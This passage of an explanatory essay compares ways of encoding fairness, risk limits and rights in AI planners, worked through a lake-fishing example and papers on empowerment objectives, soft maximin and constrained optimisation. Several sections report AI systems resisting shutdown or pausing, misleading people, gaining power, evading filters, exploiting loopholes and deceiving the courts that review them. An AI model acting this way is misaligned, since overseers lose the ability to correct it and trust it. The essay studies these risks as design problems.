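| 1,024 | 10 | −0.001 |

Each person's contribution to the score equals −1 divided by their effective number of goals. For a fixed population, the system therefore ranks situations in the same order as the power mean of these numbers with p = −1. No one can dominate the score by feeling more strongly than others, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Before adding up scores over time, the system applies a second curve to them, which discourages large trade-offs between people's power now and later. As a separate safeguard, the system favours high-scoring actions but doesn't always pick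 the best one.

The 2025 paper uses this form partly because it seemed natural. Heitzig and Potham derive it from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They assume that the score doesn't depend on who has which level of power, rises continuously with each person's power, and ranks two situations without regard to people whose power is the same in both. They also assume that adding an all-powerful person would change nothing. Under these axioms, the system must rank situations by summing some function f of each person's bits, and f must approach zero as power grows without limit.

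Another of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires the ranking to stay the same if every goal takes longer to attain. The system accounts for such a delay by multiplying all the probabilities by the same factor, which subtracts the same number of bits from everyone. Before the condition about all-powerful people fixes the constant, only three kinds of function satisfy this axiom. They are a straight line, an exponential that rises faster and faster, and an exponential that levels off.

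Adding either of two conditions then leaves only the exponential that levels off. One is the Pigou-Dalton principle, applied to bits. The other is that some losses of power for one person can't be offset by any gain for another who was equally powerful. The remaining function is f = −2^(−ξ × bits), up to a constant factor, where ξ is any positive number and determines how strongly the system protects the least powerful. The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1, as in the table.

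### Why a person's last choice is not for sale

Taking away a person's last bit, which reduces two certain options to one, lowers their contribution from −0.5 to −1, a loss of 0.5. Another person who starts with one bit contributes −0.5 and can approach zero but never reach it, so they always gain less than 0.5. Someone who starts with more than one bit has even less to gain. Therefore no increase, however large, in the power of one other person who already has at least one bit can justify the loss. Heitzig and Potham connect this with the idea of minimal individual rights.

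At ξ = 1 the protection holds against one beneficiary but not two. If two other people each go from two certain options to five, each contribution rises from −0.5 to −0.2. Their combined gain of 0.6 outweighs the loss of 0.5 from taking away one person's last bit. In general, the 2026 paper proves that a person's last bit is safe against k other people who start with one bit each if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. Protecting it against a million people takes ξ = 20, and against eight billion, ξ = 33.

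The guarantee also assumes that the beneficiaries already have one bit. Someone with no choices contributes −1, and giving that person four certain options adds 0.75. At ξ = 1, the system would take away another person's last choice to do this. That may be defensible, since one person is left without a choice either way, but it means the system could take anyone's last bit while others have none.

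Heitzig and Potham calculate that, above this level, when a person with many options loses one, the loss is offset if someone with equally many gains two, or if someone with twice as many gains five.

Another problem is that adding a person to the population lowers the score, unless that person is all-powerful and leaves it unchanged. Five people with three bits each score −0.625, and six such people score −0.75. A system that could influence the number of births would therefore have a reason to prevent births, whereas a planner maximising total welfare has a reason to encourage them. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics in very large settings but don't resolve them.

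The only experiment in the two papers is a small one in the 2025 paper. It uses a gridworld, a simulated world of square cells, with one robot and one human. The human wants to reach a cell behind a locked door. The robot has no information about this goal and receives no reward for it. In each of five training runs with different random seeds, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the measure of individual power can produce helpful behaviour in a very simple setting. With only one human, the experiment couldn't test how the system trades one person's power against another's.

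### Incentives that come with the power objective

Heitzig and Potham name several incentives that may be unwanted:

- The system might mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs help them to coordinate and so to attain more goals.
- It might refuse to let people destroy it, and sometimes even to let them pause it.
- It might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance through research whose results only it can understand.
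- It might move power from some people to others, or from one time to another.

They point out that the system would do these things only when doing so raises total human power by its own measure, so it is unclear whether the effects are undesirable. This defence is weak because they also say that their measures will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.

The effect on the pause button matters most for safety, because pausing a system is one way to correct a faulty measure. In a mathematical example, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100. The robot usually disables its destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. It keeps the pause button working only if the probability that the person will press it is below roughly one in 11 at each opportunity. The higher the robot's estimate of its own usefulness, the less likely it is to let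 itself be paused, and a faulty world model could inflate that estimate.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could modify the system by penalising it for differences between what people believe about each other and what it expects. Designers could also make it assume a small chance that it will break down or start working against people, which would give it a reason not to let people become dependent on it. Heitzig and Potham also call for independent testers to look for failures in the whole approach.

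### Objectives with a target

With any of the curves so far, more is always better, if only slightly. A homeostatic objective, named after the way a body regulates its temperature, instead has a target, and the score falls when the quantity is above or below it.

Suppose the planner scores each household at −(x − 8)², where x is the number of tonnes the household receives that month. The planner gives each household 8 tonnes and leaves 60 in the water, although it could take another 10 without reducing next month's stock. Giving all 50 tonnes to one household scores −42² − 4 × 8² = −2,020, because that household has far too much and the other four have nothing. A catch of 40 tonnes also leaves the margin the lake needed in the earlier disease example.

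The margin depends on the target. With a target of 12 tonnes per household, a planner that considers only the current month takes 60 tonnes in each of the first two months and the remaining 40 in the third, which ends the fishery. Giving the lake its own target can prevent this. If the planner also subtracts (60 − R)², where R is the tonnes left in the water, it compromises on 8.7 tonnes per household and leaves 56.7, so the lake refills every month. Squaring helps because it makes one large miss worse than several small ones.

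A planner given a target can still have reason to take extreme actions. The average squared deviation from the target equals the square of the average deviation plus the variance, so a planner that is on target on average can still improve its score by making the result more certain. It might take drastic measures to eliminate a tiny remaining risk. Using an acceptable range instead of a single target reduces this incentive, because variation within the range doesn't affect the score.

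Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, combine several objectives in a related way. The objectives can be different values, such as completing a task and avoiding damage, or different people's preferences. The system transforms the score on each objective so that losses count for more than gains, and then adds the results. This behaves somewhat like maximising the minimum, but gains on the other objectives still count, so they call it soft maximin. Three of their functions treat all objectives alike:

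| Score on one objective | ELA: 1 − e^(−x) | SFELLA: ln(x + 1) above zero, 1 − e^(−x) below | LELA: 1 − e^(−x) + x |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −19.1 | −19.1 | −22.1 |
| −1 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

Suppose an action gains 10 on one objective and loses 1 on another. A plain sum, SFELLA and LELA all accept it, but ELA rejects it because ELA never scores a gain above 1. If the loss is 3, only the plain sum accepts the action.

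A fourth function, SEBA, is closer to a homeostatic objective. It counts performance linearly, but for each safety objective it subtracts the squared distance from a target. A performance gain of 10 outweighs a deviation of 3, which subtracts 9, but not a deviation of 4, which subtracts 16. Performance has no upper limit, so a large enough gain outweighs any deviation, and safety targets of this kind discourage violations without ruling them out.

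Smith and colleagues prefer such functions to fixed thresholds partly because a designer may not know where to set a threshold. They also worry that strict maximin would cause paralysis. With dozens of objectives, almost every action makes something worse, so the system would usually do nothing. Their earlier workshop paper, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, suggests asking a human for help when the transformed sum rules out an action that the plain sum would favour and no other usable plan exists.

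### Who sets the curve and the scale

Everyone affected might agree that the worse off should come first and still disagree about p. Kim and colleagues note that small changes in p can lead to very different policies, and they propose giving decision-makers a short list of policies to choose from instead of a parameter. Their algorithm finds a set in which, for every p from −∞ to 1, at least one policy achieves a chosen fraction α of the best possible score. The size of the set grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest. In one example, a health programme with a limited budget decides which participants to contact. With α = 0.60, three policies were enough, and staff could see how each one affected different age and education groups.

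The lake needs only one policy at a standard of 0.60. The square-root division, which gives 21.4 tonnes to the favoured household and 7.1 to each of the others, achieves at least 62% of the best score for every p. The households would certainly not regard this division as equivalent to equal shares, so the standard is loose. A list of policies shows the consequences of each choice, but somebody still has to choose how to divide the fish.

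Scale is a separate problem, because the planner must know how much welfare each household gets from a tonne, and households may have reasons to misreport it. Suppose all five households are identical. Under the sum of square roots, a household that claims three times its true benefit raises its share from 10 tonnes to 21.4. Under the minimum, claiming a third of its true benefit has the same effect. Households therefore gain by exaggerating their capacity to benefit when p is positive and by understating it when p is negative.

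At p = 0 neither lie makes any difference. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* explains that ranking divisions by the product of utilities, which gives the same order as the geometric mean, doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utilities. In the first section's example, Ann and Bob get 4 and 1 from one action and 2 each from another, so the product is 4 for both actions. Multiplying Bob's numbers by ten leaves the actions tied at 40, but adding ten to his numbers breaks the tie, giving 44 and 24.

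With logarithms, then, households have a reason to lie about their zero point. If one of them convinces the planner that its first 5 tonnes only bring it up to zero, it gets 14 tonnes and each of the others gets 9. Still, designers may find it easier to check how much fish a household needs to survive than how intensely it enjoys a tonne, which would be a practical argument for logarithms.

Heitzig and Potham use probabilities to put everyone on a common scale, but the result depends on the list of goals. They acknowledge that a list may divide some goals into many more variants than others. If the model distinguishes twice as many attainable goals for one person as for another in the same position, that person's score is one bit higher and helping them gets less weight. They therefore also consider making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write the list.

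How a planner with targets behaves also depends on scale. In the example with a target of 12 tonnes per household and 60 for the lake, if the designer measures the lake's deviation in tens of tonnes instead of tonnes, its squared deviation counts for a hundredth as much. The planner then takes 59 tonnes in the first month and 58 in the second, and empties the lake in the third.

The tests of soft maximin by Smith and colleagues showed a similar sensitivity. In one gridworld, the agent has to reach a goal without pushing a box into a corner from which it can't be retrieved. SFELLA's average score during training was 11.1, but it fell to −14.4 when the researchers divided the penalty for misplacing the box by ten. With the smaller penalty, all five rules they compared, including one with a fixed safety threshold, scored between −14 and −16. Multiplying the reward for the task by 100 made almost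 no difference to SFELLA's score but lowered ELA's from 10.6 to −1.7. Across four such gridworlds, the rules eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so these scores mainly reflect mistakes made during learning.

### Protecting the lake as well as the households

A concave curve protects people's shares of a resource much better than it protects the resource itself. Suppose the planner has a discount factor of 0.4 and its world model omits the 5-tonne collapse threshold. It can still overfish while dividing the catch equally among the households.

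The curve does help a little, because it also makes the planner spread the catch over time. A planner that adds up plain monthly catches would empty the lake at once, but one that adds up their logarithms leaves 40% of the stock each month. The remaining fish double, so each month begins with 80% as many fish as the one before. After the eleventh catch, only 4.3 tonnes remain and the fishery ends.

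| What the planner adds up each month | Share of the stock left | Month in which the fishery ends |
|---|---|---|
| Catch | 0% | 1 |
| Square root of the catch | 32% | 6 |
| Logarithm of the catch | 40% | 11 |
| Minus 1/catch | 45% | 21 |

In the earlier example of a stock that grows by 5% a year and a discount rate of 6%, a planner adding logarithms would take about 73 years to halve the stock instead of fishing it out immediately. The logarithmic curve greatly slows the decline, perhaps enough for people to notice it and change the discount rate, but doesn't stop it.

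Correcting the world model narrowly prevents the collapse. The logarithm of a zero catch is minus infinity, so a planner whose model includes the threshold will never plan to cross it. With a discount factor of 0.4, it fishes the lake down over about a year until 10 tonnes remain at the start of each month. From then on it catches 5 tonnes a month and leaves 5 in the water. Each household gets one tonne instead of the 10 that a full lake could supply indefinitely, and losing one tonne of the remaining fish to disease would end the fishery.

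## Constraints: minimum guarantees, caps and permitted probabilities of harm

A concave objective makes it more expensive to sacrifice someone, but a large enough gain to others can usually still pay the price. A constraint removes the option. The planner still makes total welfare as large as possible, but it chooses only among actions that respect every stated limit:

maximise u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, subject to uᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every person i.

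Here bᵢ is person i's minimum guarantee. Designers can add other limits in the same way, such as a cap on the monthly catch or a maximum permitted probability that the lake collapses.

### The price of a guarantee

Suppose again that one household gets 3 units of welfare from each tonne of fish, each of the other four gets 1, and the planner has 50 tonnes to divide. If every household is guaranteed m tonnes, the planner gives each ordinary household exactly m and sends the rest to the favoured one. Total welfare is then 150 − 8m.

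| Guaranteed tonnes per household | Tonnes for the favoured household | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 | 42 | 134 |
| 5 | 30 | 110 |
| 8 | 18 | 86 |
| 10 | 10 | 70 |

The shadow price of a limit is how much the highest attainable total welfare falls when the limit becomes one unit stricter. Guaranteeing one more tonne to one ordinary household lowers the total by 2 units, because the favoured household loses 3 and the ordinary household gains 1. A limit that the planner would have respected anyway has a shadow price of zero.

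The square-root objective in the previous section gave the ordinary households 7.1 tonnes each, about the same as a guarantee of 7 tonnes would. But if the favoured household got 30 units from each tonne instead of 3, the square-root planner would cut the others to 1.5 tonnes each. With a guarantee of 5 tonnes, they would still get 5, and only the guarantee's shadow price would change, rising from 2 units to 29. Whether this fixed allocation is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the figure of 30.

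### Limits on a plan over time

Engineers usually model decisions over time as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, and the reward at each step. A constrained Markov decision process also attaches a cost to each step. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe exploration, gives the standard problem as finding the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected discounted reward J_r among those whose expected discounted cost J_c is at most β. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), linear programming can in principle solve this problem when the model is known and has few states and actions.

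In larger problems, the system often learns by trial and error to maximise

J_r − λ(J_c − β),

where λ is a multiplier that changes during learning. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, λ grows while the policy exceeds its cost budget, so unsafe behaviour brings a heavier penalty. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the policy adapts quickly while λ rises slowly, until the policy meets the limit. If the process settles in a well-behaved problem, λ ends up equal to the shadow price.

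The budget β limits only the average discounted cost. Suppose a collapse of the lake costs 1, β is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99 a month. The planner may then take a 1% risk of immediate collapse, or plan a certain collapse just over 38 years from now, when discounting reduces the cost to less than 0.01. Designers who want to protect later generations need an undiscounted cost or a separate limit for each period.

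The learning itself can also do harm. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) reports that the multiplier method often violates the constraints during training, since the current λ may still permit an unsafe policy. As an extreme case, suppose the lake's planner must learn to give each ordinary household 5 tonnes, and λ is a bonus for each tonne they receive. While λ is below 2, they get nothing. Once it passes 2, they get all 50 tonnes, or 12.5 each. The planner can then average 5 tonnes per household by giving them everything in 40% of the rounds and nothing in the rest. It could safely learn this way in a simulator, but not on real households.

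### Why a fixed penalty is different

Developers often skip the adjustment and choose a penalty in advance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is often the wrong default for requirements meant to be non-negotiable. The lake example illustrates their main point, because no fixed bonus makes the planner choose 5 tonnes per household. If the bonus is below 2, the planner gives households nothing, if it is above 2, the planner gives them everything, and at exactly 2 the planner is indifferent.

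Their example is to minimise cos x, with x between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin x at or below some limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30°. But if c × sin x is added to the objective instead, every c below 1 leads to 90°, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 leads to 0°, which meets the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. In convex problems, roughly those without such all-or-nothing jumps, the right penalty can reproduce the constrained answer, but it still has to be found. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to set at least half its parameters to zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can meet the requirement in one.

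A penalty works better if it applies only to violations. If the planner loses 3 units for each tonne a household falls short of 5, it will give each household exactly 5 tonnes, because 3 exceeds the shadow price of 2. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) finds that a large enough penalty for failure makes the optimal policy safe, and that the size needed depends on discounting and on how the system behaves. For a planner that knows the lake's rules exactly, a penalty worth 1.7 tonnes is enough to prevent collapse at γ = 0.4, but at γ = 0.1 the penalty must be worth 4.4 tonnes.

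The protection lasts only while the penalty exceeds the shadow price. If the favoured household starts to get 10 units from each tonne, the shadow price rises to 9, and the planner will accept the penalty of 3 and let the other households starve. Designers could set an enormous penalty to be safe, but *Safe Value Functions* warns that this can make the system explore poorly and the calculation numerically unstable.

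Ramirez and colleagues also argue that guarantees are better for accountability than penalties. Anyone can check and contest a guarantee of 5 tonnes, and lowering it to 4 is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty from 3 to 1.5 harms the households more, yet it can pass for routine tuning. This argument doesn't depend on which method finds better solutions. Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a system that respects a limit on its training data may violate it on new data.

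### Welfare guarantees as linear constraints

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) apply minimum guarantees to AI systems that choose between two options, such as two answers to a question. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. A system's impact is a list of numbers, one for each feature. They calculate it by taking the difference between the two options' features for each question, multiplying it by the fraction of the time the system picks the first option minus one half, and averaging the results over all the questions the system will face.

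Each person's welfare, measured relative to a system that tosses a coin, is a weighted sum of the numbers in that list. The attainable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and a guarantee that a person's welfare won't fall below a given level cuts this shape with a plane. Maximising total welfare subject to such guarantees is therefore a linear programme, which computers solve routinely.

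Suppose a system faces two kinds of question equally often. On the first kind, picking option A over option B gives Ann and Bob 4 more units each and Carl 6 fewer. On the second kind, A gives each of the three 2 more units than B.

| | Always picks A | Carl guaranteed 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A on the first kind | 100% | 67% |
| Ann's and Bob's welfare, each | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| Carl's welfare | −1 | 0 |
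| Total | 2 | 1.67 |

Raising Carl's welfare by 1 unit lowers the total by a third of a unit. This is the shadow price of his guarantee. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the constrained choice also maximises an ordinary weighted sum, in which each person's weight is their original weight plus the shadow price of their guarantee. Carl's weight becomes 4/3. On the first kind of question, his weighted loss of 8 then equals Ann's and Bob's combined gain, so the two options tie and the system can mix them in whatever proportion meets the guarantee. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that each further tightening of a guarantee lowers the total by at least as much as the last.

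Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the preferences of 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset mentioned earlier. Both maximising the plain sum and standard preference training left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. With guarantees, nobody fell below the chosen level, but mean welfare declined as that level rose. Most of the decline came from a small number of people whose guarantees were binding, and including them lowered everyone else's welfare. This last finding is less certain than the rest, because estimates of people's effects on one another from two random halves of each annotator's choices correlated at only 0.39.

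A second family of constraints, externality limits, restricts how far accommodating any one person may reduce the average welfare of everyone else below a reference level. Binding guarantees give more weight to people who would otherwise suffer, while binding externality limits give relatively less weight to people whose wishes would greatly reduce others' welfare. A "public spirit" rule also limits the loss a person must accept in proportion to the social gain. On a scale from 0 to 1, a setting of 0.8 requires a person to accept a loss of up to 4 units for each unit by which average welfare rises, and a setting of 0 requires no loss.

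Externality limits can't replace minimum guarantees, because each limit protects only the average welfare of the other households. In the lake example, if the reference is equal shares and the average welfare of the others may fall by at most 2 units, the planner can give 18 tonnes to the favoured household, 32 to one of its neighbours and none to the other three. This allocation meets every household's limit.

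The guarantees are also averages over all the questions a system faces. Carl's welfare of 0 combines a loss on one kind of question with a gain on the other. If the loss meant losing his home, a designer would also want a limit on that event.

### Three ways to keep the lake able to refill

When results are uncertain, the same instruction can lead to quite different limits. Suppose that each month the fish double with probability 0.9 and multiply by only 1.6 with probability 0.1, so that on average they multiply by 1.96. The designers tell the planner to keep the lake able to refill, meaning that a full lake should be back at 100 tonnes by the next month.

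| Reading | Condition on the catch C | Largest catch |
|---|---|---|
| On average | 1.96 × (100 − C) ≥ 100 | 49.0 |
| With at least 90% probability | 2 × (100 − C) ≥ 100 | 50 |
| With at least 95% probability | 1.6 × (100 − C) ≥ 100 | 37.5 |

Under the average reading, surplus growth in good months can make up for bad ones, although a full lake cannot hold the surplus. If the designers count only the fish that fit, the average reaches 100 only when the lake refills in both good and bad months, and the largest catch falls to 37.5.

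The other two readings are chance constraints. Raising the required probability from 90% to 95% reduces the catch by a quarter, but raising it from 95% to certainty doesn't reduce the catch further, because the lake has only one bad case. A chance constraint also doesn't account for how bad the permitted failures are. If a bad month killed all the fish instead of slowing their growth, the 90% reading would still allow a catch of 50, while the average reading would lower it from 49 to 44.4.

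If a monthly limit permits a 10% chance of a bad month, the probability of at least one bad month in a year is 72%. The planner therefore has to reapply the limit to the current stock each month instead of treating 50 tonnes as a fixed quota. If a bad month leaves 80 tonnes, the 90% reading allows a catch of 30 tonnes, and the lake will probably refill.

All these limits depend on the accuracy of the planner's world model. If that model gives bad months a probability of 4%, the 95% reading again allows a catch of 50. A planner that watches the lake for a year has a 28% chance of seeing no bad month.

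### Limiting the average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. With a catch of 50, the lake falls 20 tonnes short in the worst 10% of months. If the designers limit the average shortfall in those months to 10 tonnes, the planner must leave enough fish for the lake to reach 90 tonnes even when growth is 1.6, so the largest catch is 43.75. This is between the largest catches allowed by the two chance constraints, and unlike the limit under the 90% reading, it would shrink if bad months became worse.

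The limit gives less protection when the average covers a larger fraction of cases. Half of the worst 20% of months are normal, which brings the average shortfall at a catch of 50 down to 10 tonnes, so the limit of 10 would allow the full 50. A large fraction also gives very rare disasters little weight. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all 100 tonnes adds only 1 tonne to the average of the worst 10% of cases. To protect the lake from such a disaster, the designers would have to average over a fraction close to one in a thousand, and the planner has the least evidence about cases that rare.

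### Separate risks and shared ones

A planner also has to know whose risk it should limit. Suppose each of 8 billion people has a separate one-in-a-million risk of death. About 8,000 of them will die, almost certainly between 7,500 and 8,500. Now suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies together. The expected number of deaths is again 8,000, so a planner that adds up expected welfare over people now alive is indifferent between the two. (A total that also counts future people would rank the shared risk as worse, because extinction prevents their lives too.)

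Many people would consider the shared risk worse. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent, examines a safety assessment that put a particle collider's chance of causing a catastrophe at no more than two in 100 million. A risk of that size is about one person's annual risk of dying in a shark attack, but in a world of six billion it amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that even this number understates how bad the risk is, because people are risk-averse about global catastrophes. On this view, a risk is negligible only if expected deaths are well below one, and how far below depends on how risk-averse people are.

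*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal debate to Ralph Keeney. He called a planner catastrophe-averse if, between two distributions of losses with the same average, it prefers the less spread-out one. In 1980 he proved that, when risks are independent, catastrophe aversion conflicts with sharing risk equally. Suppose resources can either fully protect two of three people or give each person an independent two-thirds chance of survival. Fully protecting two means exactly one death. Equal protection also means one death on average, but with a 30% chance that nobody dies and a 4% chance that all three do.

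Bernard and colleagues showed in 2018 that the conflict can disappear when risks depend on one another. If a lottery picks one of the three to go without protection, everyone has the same risk and exactly one person still dies. But under equal protection all three might instead live or die together, and a planner often doesn't know which pattern applies. Blanchet and colleagues prove that in Keeney's model, spreading protection more equally always increases uncertainty about the distribution of total losses. A planner that judges each option by its worst possible distribution therefore has a reason to leave someone unprotected.

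Critics of catastrophe aversion reply that a death is no worse for the person who dies because others die too. In a population of 8 billion, a one-in-a-million risk of losing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so a planner that prefers 9,000 separate deaths accepts 1,000 more expected deaths to avoid that risk.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey has defended judging risks by how people end up, which can reverse the ranking. For each possible outcome, his method finds the level of welfare that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it, then averages those levels over the outcomes. Suppose survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the designers use the square-root power mean from the previous section.

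| Two people | One dies, chosen by lot | Both die or neither, by coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Each person's risk | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that both die | 0% | 50% |
| Score after the event | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A planner that looks only at each person's prospects before the event ranks the coin toss and the lot equally, as does one that simply adds up welfare. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers the lot. A planner that judges after the event prefers the coin toss, because the two people always end up equal. It gives the lot a value of 0.25, the same as it gives to choosing Ann to die without a lot.

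Designers can limit both kinds of risk without settling this dispute. A cap on each person's risk rules out singling out Ann in advance, but a cap of one in a million would still permit a shared one-in-a-million risk of extinction. Designers could also require that the chance of more than a million simultaneous deaths not exceed one in a billion. The shared risk exceeds that limit a thousandfold, although the separate risks easily meet it.

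### Guarantees for many people at once

Suppose 1,000 people each have a guarantee, and the designers want at most a 5% chance that any guarantee fails. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so limiting each person's risk to 5%/1,000 = 0.005% is enough.

The union bound works however the risks are related, but it may be stricter than necessary. If the failures are independent, each person's risk could be only slightly higher, at 0.00513% instead of 0.005%. If all the guarantees can fail only together, each person's risk could be the full 5%, so the union bound is a thousand times too strict. Allowing each person a 5% risk when the failures are independent would almost certainly break the joint guarantee, because the individual guarantees would fail for about 50 people.

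A risk of 0.005% is also difficult to verify. Being 95% confident that a monthly failure rate is that low would require about 60,000 months (5,000 years) of observation without a failure. For 8 billion people, the permitted risk would be about six in a trillion each. Designers of large systems may have to settle for a limit on how many guarantees fail, or rely on a physical reason why the guarantees can't fail, such as a store of food large enough for everyone.

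### Negative rights as constraints

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes a list of limits that would apply to every civilian AI system, whatever its goal. Negative rights protect people from interference, for example with their lives, bodies or property. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, entitle people to something, and Bajgar and Horenovsky leave those mainly to states. A household at the lake might therefore have a right not to have its fish confiscated by the planner, but no right to receive 5 tonnes a month. But if the planner controls all access to the lake, giving a household nothing looks very much like interference.

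Under one proposal, an AI system predicts whether a court or similar body would judge a plan to violate someone's rights. It blocks plans whose expected harm exceeds a threshold and discourages the rest in proportion to their expected harm. The threshold has to be extremely low but not zero, because practically every action carries some risk and a zero threshold would prevent the system from doing almost anything.

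They also calculate how large a penalty would enforce such a threshold. If a system can earn at most R from its main task and should never accept a probability p of violating a right, the penalty should be R/p. For a lake planner with γ = 0.99, R is about 5,000 tonnes, so a threshold of one in 1,000 requires a penalty of 5 million. A plan with that much risk then has an expected penalty of 5,000, equal to the most it could gain. The method works only if the reward has an upper limit, which, as explained earlier, changes the planner's attitude to risk. Small risks can also accumulate if the threshold applies separately to each month's plan. A planner that stays just under one in 1,000 every month has an 11% chance of a violation within ten years.

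### When no action meets every limit

After the storm in the earlier example, only 30 tonnes remain and five households need 10 each to survive. No division can guarantee every household 10 tonnes, so the constrained problem has no solution. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that a system that finds no clearly permissible plan should do nothing, if that is safe, or ask people. Doing nothing at the lake would starve everyone, so under their suggestion the system should ask people.

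Designers can avoid some of these cases in advance. Wojtowicz and colleagues' guarantee that nobody does worse than under a coin toss is always feasible, because the system can toss coins. Designers can also calculate the highest minimum that everyone could receive and set no guarantee above it. A shock may still make the guarantees impossible to meet, so the planner needs a second rule for choosing which to break. After the storm, the total shortfall is 20 tonnes whether all five households get 6 tonnes each or three get 10 and two get nothing, so minimising the total doesn't favour either division. Minimising the largest shortfall gives every household 6 tonnes and saves none of them, while minimising the number of broken guarantees saves three.

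### Who chooses the numbers

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Under a guarantee of 5 tonnes, 4.9 is a violation and 5.1 is acceptable, although the two are almost the same to a hungry household. The guarantee also doesn't require anything beyond the threshold, so in the first table the planner leaves every ordinary household exactly at its minimum. Combining a guarantee with a concave objective reduces this problem, because it gives the planner a reason to provide more to households just above the threshold.

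Shadow prices can help in choosing a number, since they show how much total welfare would be lost for each further tonne of protection, but they don't show whether the protection is worth that loss. Existing practice offers some guidance. Bajgar and Horenovsky note that American society tolerated about 1.3 road deaths per 10,000 vehicles in 2018, though they think advanced AI systems might achieve far lower rates in some uses.

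Whoever sets the limits has considerable power. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this but observe that developers already exercise such power when they decide whose ratings to train on, and that written guarantees at least let people challenge the consequences. They leave open who should set the limits. Bajgar and Horenovsky would start with rights that nearly every country already protects, list them in an international convention and let courts interpret them. They admit that governments might weaken the list during negotiations or ignore it afterwards. People with guarantees also have a reason to exaggerate their needs, since a household that needs 5 tonnes will receive 8 if it convinces the planner that it needs 8.

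### Keeping to the letter of a limit

A planner that must deliver 5 tonnes of fish a month to each household could deliver fish that nobody can eat. Bajgar and Horenovsky discuss this as the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which a system whose best plan is forbidden looks for the closest plan that satisfies the wording of the rule but not its purpose. They recommend general rights partly because narrow rules leave more room for such plans.

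They also recommend training the system on an objective that combines its main task with the penalty for violating rights. A system that optimised only for its main task, while a separate filter blocked bad plans, would have an incentive to find ways past the filter. This recommendation seems to conflict with Ramirez and colleagues, who warn against turning requirements into penalties. An adjustable multiplier partly reconciles the two positions, because the system optimises for the limit during training and the designers still state the level it must meet.

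Making the limit part of the objective can still leave a system with an incentive to deceive the court it must satisfy. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that courts should be able to revise their judgments later, with better AI tools, so that a system can't rely on its deception going undetected. They also suggest having the system predict the results of each plan before a random draw decides whether the plan goes ahead. If it doesn't, a future court evaluates the prediction, and the system can't influence that court by carrying out the plan. They still regard manipulation of the court as one of the main unsolved problems with their proposal.

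## Allowing only actions from which recovery remains possible

A planner can meet every limit this month and still leave the lake in a state from which no later plan can keep meeting them. Suppose the lake must supply at least 25 tonnes of fish a month, 5 for each household, and the stock has fallen to 49 tonnes. If the planner catches 25 tonnes each month, the stock at the start of the next four months is 48, 46, 42 and 34 tonnes. The sixth month starts with only 18 tonnes, too little to supply the households.

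The planner couldn't have avoided this after the stock reached 49. Catching more would have caused the shortage sooner, and it wasn't allowed to catch less than the minimum. With one more tonne at the start, the 25 tonnes left in the water would have doubled back to 50 every month, and the lake could have fed everyone for ever. A safeguard against such losses has to test both an action's immediate result and what remains possible afterwards.

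### The viability kernel

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory, a branch of control theory, for this kind of problem. Its main concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can stay within the limits for ever. If K is the set of acceptable states, then

Viab(K) = {s in K : some policy keeps every later state in K}.

*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition. The lake's minimum catch limits actions as well as states, so K has to cover both, as it does in *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011). The practical reason, given in *Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models* (2009), is that production limits in a fishery depend on the catch.

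We can find the lake's kernel by elimination. To supply 25 tonnes this month and leave the 5 that prevent collapse, the lake must hold at least 30. To do the same next month as well, it must hold at least 40 now, so that the 15 left after this month's catch can double to 30. Each further month raises the requirement, to 45, 47.5, 48.75 and so on towards 50. A planner that checks only a fixed number of months ahead will therefore always accept some stocks just under 50 that cannot keep supplying 25 tonnes a month without collapsing.

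The kernel depends on the minimum catch:

| Minimum monthly catch | Stock needed to supply it this month | Stock needed to supply it for ever |
|---|---|---|
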